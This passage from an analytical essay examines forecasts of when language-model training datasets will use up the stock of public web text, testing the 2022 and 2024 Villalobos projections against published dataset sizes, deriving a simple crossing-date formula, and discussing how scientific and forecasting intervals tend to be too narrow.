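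The ratio of tokens to parameters is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models, a newer design in which only some of the parameters process each token. DeepSeek (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per parameter, or about 670 per active parameter. Only active parameters use compute, so the training run took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP. The compute-optimal formula would give 5.7 trillion tokens for that budget, about a sixth of what DeepSeek used. The 20-to-1 rule comes from models in which every parameter is active, and developers who have moved to mixture-of-experts models use much more text for the same compute.

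### How far it pays to overtrain

Villalobos and colleagues also tried to work out how much overtraining would be most profitable. In their model, a developer has a fixed compute budget that must cover both training and use, and chooses the model size, the amount of data and the price so as to maximise

profit = (tokens sold) × (price − 2N) − 6ND

where 2N is the cost of producing one token and 6ND the cost of training, with money measured in units of compute. Sales depend on quality and price:

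tokens sold = constant × loss^(−r) × price^(−h)

Here loss means only the part that a developer can reduce. The exponent r measures how strongly customers respond to better models, and h measures how strongly they respond to lower prices. When h is 1, total spending is the same at any price. When h is above 1, a price cut raises total spending, so a developer gains by making the model small and cheap. Villalobos and colleagues argue that r must be at least about 7. The loss of a compute-optimal model falls slowly, in proportion to compute to the power of −0.15, so with a smaller r, sales would grow more slowly than the compute used for training.

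Villalobos and colleagues find that with r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable policy is almost compute-optimal and the crossing comes in 2030. Raising h to 2 leads to roughly fivefold overtraining and moves the crossing to 2027. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, overtraining increases with the size of the training run, reaching about a hundredfold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the crossing comes in 2025. The 2030 date is later than their headline median of 2028, probably because these calculations use only the compute-based projection and not the historical one.

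The model is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the date is to commercial decisions. Villalobos and colleagues chose values for r and h on general grounds rather than measuring them, and changing h from 1.1 to 2 moves the crossing by three years. They also left out the cost of gathering text, which would presumably rise as text became scarcer.

The early end of the range has the weakest support. Hundredfold overtraining means 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the scaling law in the profit model comes from Hoffmann's experiments, which stayed below about 100 tokens per parameter. If Sardana and colleagues are right that such laws exaggerate the value of extra tokens at high ratios, overtraining stops being profitable at a lower ratio than the profit model implies. The largest datasets that developers disclosed in 2025 were also far smaller than the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens.

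### The datasets of 2025 and 2026

More than two years of new models are now available to test the projection. If the largest dataset had 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, growth of 2.4-fold a year gives about 36 trillion a year later and 160 trillion by the end of 2026. The low and high ends of the 95% interval for the growth rate give 80 trillion and 300 trillion for the end of 2026.

The table compares this trend with published dataset sizes. The figures are from Epoch AI's list, except the last, which is from DeepSeek.

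| Model | Published | Tokens (trillions) | Trend at that date (trillions) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 27 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 37 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 | 44 |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 | 47 |
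| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 97 |

The projection did very well for the first year. Qwen3 was almost exactly on the line and Llama 4 was slightly below it, though Llama 4 also handles images, so part of its 30 trillion tokens is probably not text. The low figures for Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 matter less, because the line is meant to track the largest dataset, so most models will fall below it.

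DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a bigger problem for the projection. Its dataset is slightly smaller than Qwen3's of a year earlier and about a third of the size the trend implies. Even growth at the low end of the interval would have led to 56 trillion tokens by then. In the two years between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest dataset in the table grew 2.4-fold, which is the growth the trend predicts for one year. But one model is weak evidence about a whole year, and the disclosure of a single larger dataset could overturn the comparison.

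The published totals may overstate the demand for human-written text. A developer that reports training on 33 trillion tokens may be counting every token the model processed, including repeats, whereas the forecast concerns distinct tokens. The total may also include text written by other models, which does not use up the stock of human text.

### The 150-trillion-token exception

Epoch AI also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025 for anyone to download, at an estimated 150 trillion tokens, three times the trend at the time. OpenAI disclosed only that the dataset contained "trillions of tokens" and that the training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

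Epoch AI puts the training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 5.13 billion active parameters, according to OpenAI's technical description. Dividing the compute by six times the number of active parameters gives about 160 trillion tokens, close to the listed figure.

The token estimate depends heavily on how fast the chips ran. Epoch AI's compute figure implies about 650 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H100 can in theory do about 1,000 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, but real training runs fall well short of these peaks. At 400 trillion operations per second, the same calculation gives about 100 trillion tokens.

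Even if gpt-oss-120b was trained on 150 trillion tokens, they were probably not all different. The median estimate of distinct, usable text on the indexed web is about 100 trillion tokens. OpenAI describes a single dataset for gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and Epoch AI lists 23 trillion tokens for the smaller model. If both models were trained on the same dataset, the larger one may have gone through about 23 trillion tokens six or seven times, which would put its dataset well below the trend. The 150 trillion figure therefore does not prove that datasets have kept growing.

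Estimates of this kind are common. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, explains that developers often don't report compute, model size or dataset size. When too little is known about a model, Epoch AI has inferred its training compute from benchmark scores. Converting that figure into tokens would add uncertainty about overtraining to the uncertainty about compute. Epoch AI labels estimates "Confident" if it considers them accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. On the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, a factor of 3 is fifteen months of growth and a factor of 10 is more than two and a half years. Few estimates are therefore precise enough to show whether the trend has held since 2024.

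### The developers who publish nothing

The comparison is missing the most important datasets. Epoch AI's list has no dataset size for any of Anthropic's Claude models, any of Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-5 or any Grok model after xAI's first. It does have figures for GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, which were among the leading models of their day. Villalobos and colleagues could fit their trend to a sample that included leading models, but anyone who tests it now has to rely mainly on models from developers with less compute.

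Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP by the calculation above, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, fifty times as much. If xAI had trained Grok 4 compute-optimally, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, close to the 44 trillion that the trend implies for July 2025. With fivefold overtraining, it would have needed about 91 trillion. Either figure is possible. The true figure could also be smaller, because some of the compute may have gone into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Reinforcement learning uses compute without requiring more text.

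The growth of training datasets seems to have slowed sharply since the spring of 2025 among developers who publish their figures. The companies with the most compute probably have larger datasets, in which case the published figures understate demand by an unknown amount.

### How far compute still has to go

The compute trend offers another check, because it doesn't depend on anyone disclosing a dataset. Training Grok 4 took a hundredth of the 5 × 10^28 FLOP at which the curves were to meet. A hundredfold increase takes about 2.9 years at fivefold growth a year, or between 2.6 and 3.3 years across Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest training run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, as Villalobos and colleagues expected. It would reach 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the figure for fivefold overtraining, around the start of 2027.

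A year or more after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run, although fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A compute-optimal run of that size would use about 90 trillion tokens. Either the largest runs are growing more slowly, or developers no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their size. A real slowdown would delay the point when demand for data exceeds supply, but undisclosed growth would not change the projected date of 2028.

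## From two uncertain curves to an uncertain date

How much a slowdown in demand would delay the crossing depends on the size of the gap between the two curves and how fast it closes. Villalobos and colleagues used simulation to turn their uncertainty about the curves into an interval for the date. A much simpler formula gives nearly the same median and makes it easier to see where the uncertainty comes from. The formula and the calculations below are a rough check on the published forecast, not part of it.

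### The crossing formula

Suppose that both curves grow at constant rates. Call the largest dataset today D0 and the effective stock S, and measure their growth rates, gD and gS, in orders of magnitude a year. After t years the largest dataset has D0 × 10^(gD × t) tokens and the stock has S × 10^(gS × t). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

log10(D0) + gD × t = log10(S) + gS × t

t = log10(S/D0) / (gD − gS)

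The top of the fraction is the gap between the stock and the dataset, in orders of magnitude, and the bottom is how fast that gap closes.

If the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens and the largest dataset is 15 trillion, the size of Llama 3's in April 2024, the dataset has to grow twentyfold, or 1.30 orders of magnitude, to match the stock. At the historical rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, and with a stock that doesn't grow, this takes 1.30/0.38 = 3.4 years, so the curves cross in September 2027. The published median is 2028. Villalobos and colleagues started from about 10 trillion tokens, which adds half a year, and they let the stock grow by up to 10% a year, which adds as much as five months more. With both changes, the formula also gives 2028.

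The formula also comes close to another result in the 2024 paper. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding text from closed platforms and private messages would raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the crossing by about a year and a half. That total is three to six times the text on the indexed web, depending on the estimate of the web's size, so the formula gives a delay of 1.3 to 2.0 years.

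It also roughly accounts for the change between the two forecasts. Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of usable text from about 10 trillion tokens in 2022 to 300 trillion in 2024, and the expected date moved from 2024 to 2028. A thirtyfold increase is 1.48 orders of magnitude, which takes 3.9 years at the historical growth rate. The match is partly luck, because the 2022 forecast assumed slower growth, with datasets doubling every 15.8 months (0.23 orders of magnitude a year).

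### Changing one input at a time

In the table below, one input of the September 2027 calculation changes at a time. The low and high values for the stock and for dataset growth are the ends of the intervals in the 2024 forecast. The exception is the growth rate of 0.57, which is Epoch AI's newer figure of 3.7-fold a year.

| Input changed | Value | Years from April 2024 | Crossing |
|---|---|---:|---|
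| None | | 3.4 | September 2027 |
| Effective stock | 100 trillion tokens | 2.2 | mid-2026 |
| Effective stock | 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.8 | early 2029 |
| Dataset growth (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.27 | 4.8 | early 2029 |
| Dataset growth | 0.48 | 2.7 | early 2027 |
| Dataset growth | 0.57 | 2.3 | mid-2026 |
| Starting dataset | 10 trillion tokens | 3.9 | early 2028 |
| Growth of the stock | 10% a year | 3.8 | early 2028 |
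| Dataset growth | 0.10 | 13.0 | 2037 |

If demand keeps growing at its historical rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years (1/0.38). Forecasters who don't know whether the web holds 100 trillion or 1,000 trillion usable tokens can therefore still predict the date to within a year and a half either way. In the 2022 forecast, the top of the 90% interval for the combined stock of text was about a thousand times the bottom. Yet on the historical trend in dataset size, the 90% interval for when developers would use up that stock spanned only eleven years, from 2028 to 2039.

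The same arithmetic applies to other quantities that grow quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, but if time horizons double every seven months, roughly the trend from 2019 to early 2025, they grow elevenfold in about two years.

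For a resource that people use up, the formula is slightly different. The text curves cross when a single dataset is as large as the stock, whereas oil runs out when the production of all the years together equals the reserves. The physicist Albert Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, worked out how long such a resource lasts when consumption grows exponentially:

lifetime = (1/k) × ln(kR/r0 + 1)

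R is the size of the resource, r0 is current consumption per year and k is the fractional growth of consumption per year. Bartlett used the formula to draw up a table for American oil, with growth rates in the rows and estimates of the reserves in the columns. The American Physical Society describes his example of world oil, in which known supplies last 35 years if production rises by 7% a year. By the same formula, ten times as much oil would last 67 years. Extra reserves therefore delay the end less than one might expect, as the geologist M. King Hubbert found when he forecast the peak of oil production. A tenfold error in the reserves still moves the date by 32 years, more than it would for training data, because oil use grows far more slowly than training datasets have.

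### When demand slows

The last row of the table shows how much the crossing date depends on the growth rate of datasets. If they grow by only 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, or 26%, a tenfold error in the stock moves the crossing by ten years. The interval for the stock, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, then gives dates from 2032 to 2042 instead of 2026 to 2029. The slow growth of the web also matters more. If the stock grows by 10% a year, the crossing comes nine years later than with a fixed stock, compared with five months later if datasets keep growing at their historical rate.

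Growth of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year is realistic for a slow future. Epoch AI found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning took off around 2010, in line with Moore's law. If compute returned to that pace, it would grow by 0.18 a year. Compute-optimal datasets grow half as fast on this logarithmic scale, so they would grow by 0.09.

The 2022 forecast gives a separate date for each of its two projections of demand, which makes the effect of slower growth visible:

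| Stock of text in the 2022 forecast | Median crossing, historical trend | Median crossing, compute-based projection |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-quality text, 9 trillion words | 2024.5 | 2024.1 |
| All text, 741 trillion words | 2032.4 | 2040.5 |

The choice of projection hardly mattered for high-quality text, because the datasets of 2022 were already within a factor of five of the stock. For the stock of all text, which was about 80 times larger, the two projections gave dates eight years apart. The additional text delayed the crossing from 2024 to 2032 on the historical trend, and by 16 years on the compute-based projection, which flattens as compute growth slows. A forecaster who relied on the larger stock therefore needed to know much more about future demand.

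The formula also shows how much the slowdown in published datasets since the spring of 2025 would delay the crossing if it were real. Starting again from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 still gives a crossing in late 2027, because Qwen3 was almost exactly on the trend. Suppose instead that 36 trillion was still the largest dataset in June 2026, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out. If growth then returned to 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, the crossing would come in late 2028, because every month without growth delays it by a month. If datasets kept growing at about 0.18 a year, as the published record did from Llama 3 to that point, the crossing would come in late 2031, because the lower rate would apply to the whole remaining gap.

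### Combining the errors

To get an interval from the formula, one has to combine the errors in the stock and in the growth rate. Leave out the growth of the stock, which makes little difference at the historical rate, and write g for dataset growth. An error of ΔS orders of magnitude in the stock changes t by ΔS/g years. A small error Δg in the growth rate changes it by about t × Δg/g years in the opposite direction, since faster growth brings the crossing forward. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

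variance of t ≈ (sS/g)² + (t × sg/g)²

Here sS and sg are the standard deviations of the stock and the growth rate, both in orders of magnitude. The 90% interval for the stock is one order of magnitude wide. A 90% interval covers about 3.3 standard deviations of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so sS is about 0.30. The 95% interval for the growth rate, 0.27 to 0.48, covers about 3.9 standard deviations, so sg is about 0.054. Then

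(0.30/0.38)² + (3.4 × 0.054/0.38)² ≈ 0.62 + 0.24 = 0.86

Taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.9 years. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the median, so it runs from mid-2026 to about the end of 2028.

Uncertainty about the stock accounts for almost three quarters of the variance, but only because the crossing is close. An error in the stock shifts the date by the same number of years whether the crossing is near or far, while an error in the growth rate shifts it more when the crossing is further away. The two contribute equally when t × sg = sS, at about five and a half years. Beyond that, a better estimate of the growth rate would narrow the interval more than a better count of web pages.

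### Where the late tail comes from

The 80% interval published by Villalobos and colleagues runs from 2026 to 2032. It starts at about the same time as the simple interval but ends roughly three years later. Uncertainty about the stock and the historical growth rate can't explain the difference. If those were the only uncertainties, the chance that the curves haven't crossed by the start of 2032 would be about 0.1%. The published interval implies a chance of about 10%, assuming it leaves equal probability on each side.

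Most of the additional probability must come from the compute-based projection. The two projections have equal weight, so the chance that the curves haven't met by 2032 is the average of the chances under each. If that chance is almost zero under the historical trend, it must be about 20% under the compute-based projection for the average to be 10%.

The compute forecast behind that projection makes 20% plausible. In its 2022 analysis, Epoch AI simulated 10,000 possible paths for training compute. On each path, compute doubles about every six months at first, then growth slows towards the pace of Moore's law. Because the timing of the slowdown is uncertain, Epoch AI combined three scenarios in which fast growth lasts about 8, 12 or 18 more years, weighted at 75%, 20% and 5%.

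These simulations put the largest training run of 2030 at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would need about 400 trillion tokens for the middle figure, 41 trillion for the lowest and 990 trillion for the highest. The token range is lopsided, since the lowest figure is about a tenth of the middle one and the highest is only two and a half times as large. For a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for different years gives a crossing in late 2029, with a range from 2028 to late 2036. That range extends more than five times as far after the central date as before it, even though the calculation treats the stock as exactly known.

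The upper end of the published interval therefore depends heavily on judgement. Epoch AI called its weights for the three scenarios "best-guesses" and described the results as "projections, not predictions". Weighting the two demand projections equally was another judgement. Putting three quarters of the weight on the historical trend would lower the chance of a crossing after the start of 2032 from 10% to about 5%, while putting all of it on the compute projection would raise the chance to about 20%.

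Part of the late tail already looks out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above the 2022 simulations' range for that year and about equal to the low end of their range for 2030. If the 2024 forecast used those simulations unchanged, it gave some weight to futures in which compute grew more slowly than it actually did. This only partly justifies shortening the tail, because demand for text may be slowing even though compute kept growing quickly.

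### Why the late side is longer

In the 2022 forecast, the interval around every crossing date extends further after the median than before it. For all text on the historical trend, the 90% interval extends four years before the median and almost seven years after it. The published interval of 2026 to 2032 extends two years before its median of 2028 and four years after it.

One cause of the asymmetry is that the formula divides by the growth rate. Lowering the rate from 0.38 to 0.27 delays the crossing by 1.4 years, while raising it to 0.48 brings the crossing forward by only 0.7 years. The variance formula doesn't capture this because it assumes that errors in either direction have the same effect. An exact calculation with the same standard deviations gives an 80% interval from 2.3 to 4.8 years, extending from 1.1 years before the median to 1.3 years after it. This skew is slight, so division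 can't account for most of the published asymmetry.

A slowdown in demand has a larger effect. Suppose datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year until April 2027 and by 0.10 after that. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, the curves cross in mid-2026, before the slowdown begins. If it is 300 trillion, they cross in late 2028, and if it is 1,000 trillion, they cross in early 2034. The low and high stocks are about equally far from the middle one in orders of magnitude, but the low stock brings the crossing forward by less than two and a half years while the high stock delays it by more than five, because more of the growth needed to reach a larger stock happens at the slower rate.

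The timing of a slowdown matters for the same reason. In this example, the crossing comes 2.8 years later for each year earlier that the slowdown starts, unless the curves have already met. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer by around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029, because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. That interval covers most of the years in which the curves might cross. Longer runs have multiplied training compute by about 1.4 each year. Without that, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and compute-optimal datasets would grow by 0.28 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.35. This slowdown is much milder than the one in the example.

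### The chance that the curves never meet

In the formula, the curves never meet if the stock grows at least as fast as the largest dataset. If the stock grows by at most 10% a year, dataset growth would have to fall to 0.04 orders of magnitude a year or less. Developers could also stop enlarging their datasets at, say, 100 trillion tokens.

The published forecasts leave almost no room for either outcome. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that if current trends continued, "exhausting the stock of data is unavoidable", and this follows from how they built the curves. A growth rate of 0.04 is more than six standard deviations below the historical estimate of 0.38, so the chance of growth that slow is less than one in a billion if statistical error is the only uncertainty. Even if compute growth falls back to the pace of Moore's law, compute-optimal datasets still grow by 0.09 orders of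 magnitude a year, about twice as fast as the highest assumed growth of the stock, so the curves would still meet, but later.

Nobody should believe odds of one in a billion about the plans of a few companies. The statistical error describes how precisely past models determine the past growth rate, and it can't show how likely developers are to stop enlarging their datasets. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of no crossing separately and then combine it with the dates:

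chance of a crossing by a given year = (1 − chance of no crossing) × (chance of a crossing by that year if the curves do meet)

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the curves never cross and accepts the published interval if they do. The chance of a crossing by 2032 then falls from 90% to about 68%. The median moves only from 2028 to about 2029, but an 80% interval with equal tails no longer has an upper end, because there is no year by which a crossing is 90% likely. If the chance of no crossing were above 50%, there would be no median date either.

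A median and an interval don't show the probability that the curves never cross. One forecaster might put the last 10% of probability on the years from 2033 to 2040, and another might put it on no crossing. Both would report a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032, although only the second thinks developers might never use up the stock.

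## What the published intervals cover and what they leave out

The published intervals leave out the chance that the curves never meet, along with other uncertainties. The 2022 forecast is a good test of how much the intervals can miss, because the same team revised it within two years.

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues gave two 90% intervals for when developers would use up high-quality text. The interval based on the historical trend ran from mid-2023 to September 2025, and the one based on computing power ran from March 2023 to April 2025. In 2024 they gave a median date of 2028, more than two years after both intervals end. If the errors followed a normal distribution, 2028 would be about five standard deviations above the 2022 medians, and an error that large should occur no more than a few times in a million forecasts.

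The 2024 forecast gave a later date because its estimate of the data supply was larger. It also assumed that datasets would grow faster, which on its own would have made the date earlier, but the increase in estimated supply was enough to outweigh this.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Villalobos and colleagues attribute the change to the experiments on filtering and repetition. They raised their old estimate of about 10 trillion tokens roughly fivefold because filtered web text proved as good as curated text, and by another factor of 2 to 5 because developers can reuse text. This gives 100 trillion to 250 trillion tokens. The published median of 300 trillion is a little higher, probably because the count of web pages leads to about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, which is about ten times the old estimate rather than five.

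The 2022 paper's 90% interval for the stock of high-quality text ran from 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion words, or about 6 trillion to 21 trillion tokens. It covered uncertainty about how many books, papers and lines of code exist and what share of good training data they make up. It left out the possibility that developers would learn to use a much wider range of text, or to train on the same text more than once. The 2024 estimate is 14 times the top of that interval, and even a perfect count of the world's books would not have narrowed the gap.

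Villalobos and colleagues had warned readers that their assumptions were "unrealistic" and the model uncertainty "very high", meaning that they doubted their equations and definitions as well as their inputs. They also suggested that developers might find "learned metrics to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources", which is close to what happened. But the intervals in their table didn't account for these warnings. Anyone who took the table at face value would have put the chance of a crossing after September 2025 at about 5% on the historical trend, and even lower on the compute-based one.

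The 2022 and 2024 forecasts also cover different stocks of text, so it would be unfair to treat 2028 as a correction of the earlier date. The 2022 forecast's date is for high-quality text that developers use once, while the 2024 forecast's is for all web text that survives filtering, including the gain from repetition. Developers ended up using this second stock, which the 2022 forecast had not defined. The 2022 forecast also gave dates for all text of any quality, with 90% intervals from 2028.4 to 2039.2 on the historical trend and from 2034.6 to 2048.9 on the compute-based one. The new median of 2028 is later than the 2022 forecast's range for high-quality text and close to the earliest date in its intervals for all text.

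### Three confidence levels in one forecast

The 2024 forecast has wider intervals, but they are hard to compare because Villalobos and colleagues use different confidence levels for different quantities.

| Quantity in the 2024 forecast | Level | Range |
|---|---:|---|
| Raw stock of text on the indexed web | 95% | 130–2,100 trillion tokens |
| Share of web text good enough for training | 95% | 10–40% |
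| Growth of datasets (orders of magnitude a year) | 95% | 0.27–0.48 |
| Effective stock | 90% | 100–1,000 trillion tokens |
| Median dataset size, extrapolated in a chart | 90% | a band that varies by year, not a range for single models |
| Crossing date | 80% | 2026–2032 |

The abstract of the 2024 paper gives a range of 2026 to 2032 for the crossing date without a probability level. Villalobos and colleagues put the chance of a date outside that range at one in five, but a reader used to 95% intervals would think it was one in twenty. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval is about one and a half times as wide as an 80% interval like this one. Stretching the range by that much on each side of 2028 gives roughly 2025 to 2034.

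The different levels also make a small inconsistency harder to see. The top of the interval is 16 times the bottom for the raw stock, but only ten times the bottom for the effective stock. Most of that difference comes from the change of level, because a 90% interval for the raw stock would also span a factor of about ten. But the effective stock also depends on the share of good text and the gain from repetition, which are both uncertain, so its interval should be wider than that. If the errors in all three quantities are independent, and the gain from repetition has a 95% interval from 2 to 5, the 90% interval for the effective stock should span a factor of about 15. The published ends may just be rounded to powers of ten. A wider interval for the stock would add only about two months to each side of the simple interval for the date.

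### "Likely", "almost surely" and "by 2026"

In their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues describe their result for high-quality text in several ways. They write that exhaustion is "likely" before 2026, that it will come "between 2023 and 2027", and that it will "almost surely" come before 2027 if trends continue. In the conclusion, they write that the text "will be exhausted by 2026", without a probability or the condition that trends continue.

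These statements differ, although they rest on the same calculation. Fitting a normal curve to the upper half of the historical interval puts about 98% of the probability before the start of 2026 and more than 99.9% before 2027, which fits "almost surely". "Likely" suggests much less confidence, perhaps 70% or 80%, and may be closer to what the team believed after allowing for the model's weaknesses. The range from 2023 to 2027 is wider than either 90% interval and has no stated confidence level.

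How the old forecast is worded also affects how large the later revision looks. In the 2024 post, Villalobos and colleagues summarise it as "by 2024", which is its median. The new date is four years later than that, but about two years later than "before 2026", which is close to the end of the old intervals.

### Scientists' intervals are usually too narrow

Scientists often underestimate uncertainty, even in fields with more data and better-tested theories than AI forecasting has. In the paper behind the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, for example, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how fast the best model size grows with compute. One of their three methods gave an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote both data forecasts, and three colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and repeated the calculation. Their standard error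 was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 50 times as wide as the original.

They also worked out how many experiments an interval that narrow would require. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so making the interval 50 times narrower takes 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. One of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors later confirmed that the interval was too narrow because a setting made the fitting software stop too early. Each time the software refitted the curve to a new random sample of the runs, it stopped close to its starting values, so the results hardly varied. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) measured the same chart again and found an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported width. It also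 reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the values already fitted, which is a common shortcut.

The published interval was also in the wrong place, since Epoch AI's best estimate of the exponent, 0.513, is far outside it. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

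The error has little effect on the crossing date. When extrapolated from Chinchilla to the crossing, the uncertainty in the compute-optimal dataset size is less than 1% with the original interval and about 30% with Epoch AI's. At the historical growth rate, datasets grow by 30% in less than four months.

Physicists have also understated their uncertainty for more than a century. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) reviewed historical measurements of the fundamental constants and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They compare this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people estimate quantities. One reason is that some errors, such as those from a faulty instrument, affect every reading equally. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal these errors, so physicists have to guess how large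 they might be. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag*, a 2016 essay, reproduces Henrion and Fischhoff's plot of measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958. The values shift by far more than their error bars, and a dip in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing.

The interval for the number of web pages also leaves out errors that affect every reading equally.

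### How much wider should they be?

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, tried to measure the problem by pairing old measurements of particles and atomic nuclei with recent ones that were at least four times as precise, and treating the recent values as the truth. If errors were normally distributed, about 5% of the old values would be off by more than two of their stated standard errors, but in his three data sets between 15% and 30% were. About 5% were off by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times the share that a normal distribution predicts. These shares would be higher if he had not excluded old values that were off by ten or more standard errors.

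Shlyakhter models these errors by assuming that the true standard error is the stated one multiplied by a factor of at least one. A parameter u sets how much this factor varies from case to case. If u is 0, the stated standard errors are right. The model fits physical measurements with a u of about 1, and forecasts of population and energy with a u of about 3.

The forecasts he used seldom came with a stated probability. They gave low, middle and high values, and he assumed that the forecasters were 68% sure the result would fall between the low and high values. This assumption is lenient, because assuming more confidence would make their record look worse. But some forecasters may have meant the low and high values as scenarios, with no probability attached.

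In *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, Shlyakhter and Kammen compared United Nations population projections from the early 1970s with the populations of 1985. They left out 31 countries with extreme errors, which they attributed to unexpected migration, unreliable censuses and political interference in the figures. The data for the other 133 countries still fitted a u of about 3, and forecasts for industrialised countries were only slightly better.

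The energy data cover official projections for the United States in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were somewhat more accurate, but the forecasters had narrowed their ranges, so outcomes fell outside them about as often as before. The same could happen to forecasts of data exhaustion as the crossing date approaches. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examined more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors and again found that a normal distribution gives the wrong frequency for extreme results.

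Shlyakhter recommends widening new intervals by a factor based on past errors in the same field. For a 95% interval, Shlyakhter and Kammen give a factor of 1.9 if u is 1 and 4.1 if u is 3. They apply the larger factor to a United Nations projection of France's population in 2005, which widens the range from about 58.0–59.7 million to 55.2–62.1 million. The actual population was about 61 million, above the original range but inside the wider one.

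The same correction can be applied to the 2022 data forecast. For a 90% interval and u of 3, Shlyakhter's model gives a factor of about 3.7, which moves the late end of the historical interval from September 2025 to early 2029. That is just far enough to include the median of 2028 that the team published in 2024. The factor for physical measurements, about 1.8 at this level, would have moved it only to late 2026. One case can't show which factor is right for AI forecasts, and the 2028 median is itself only a forecast.

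Applying the larger factor to the 2024 forecast would move the late end of its 80% interval from 2032 to about 2041. That may be too much, because the 2024 interval is already about three and a half times as wide as the 2022 one at the same confidence level. However, most of the extra width on the late side seems to come from the chance that compute grows more slowly, so it doesn't account for another change in which text counts as usable.

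### How others report the forecast

In news coverage, readers often see only one end of the interval. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, an Associated Press story published by PBS, correctly gives the range as 2026 to 2032, but the headline gives only "as early as 2026". The headline is accurate, but if the 80% interval leaves equal probability on each side, the chance of a crossing before 2026 was only about 10%. A reader who remembers the year but forgets "as early as" will mistake an unlikely early date for the expected one.

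The year 2026 is especially confusing because it falls at opposite ends of the two forecasts' ranges. In the 2022 forecast, it was roughly the latest likely date for running out of high-quality text. In the 2024 forecast, it was the early end of the range for running out of all usable public text. An article that says AI could run out of data "by 2026" may be citing either.

Another mistake is to confuse overtraining with repetition. O'Brien describes overtraining as using the same sources several times. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does the same, and says that public text could run out by 2028, or by 2026 because of "excessive data reuse".

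This gets the effect of repetition backwards. Repetition enlarges the effective stock, which delays the crossing by between ten months and almost two years at the historical growth rate, whereas overtraining brings it forward. Shen and colleagues may have got 2026 from the paper's remark that overtraining could move the date one or two years earlier, or from the early end of the main interval. They propose training models on data from phones and other personal devices, and the need for new sources looks more urgent if reuse exhausts the supply than it does in the forecast.

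### What would count as a hit

The 2024 forecast assumes that current trends continue, so anyone who scores it has to decide whether they did and whether the crossing happened.

| What happens by the end of 2032 | The conditional forecast | The claim "developers will run out by 2032" |
|---|---|---|
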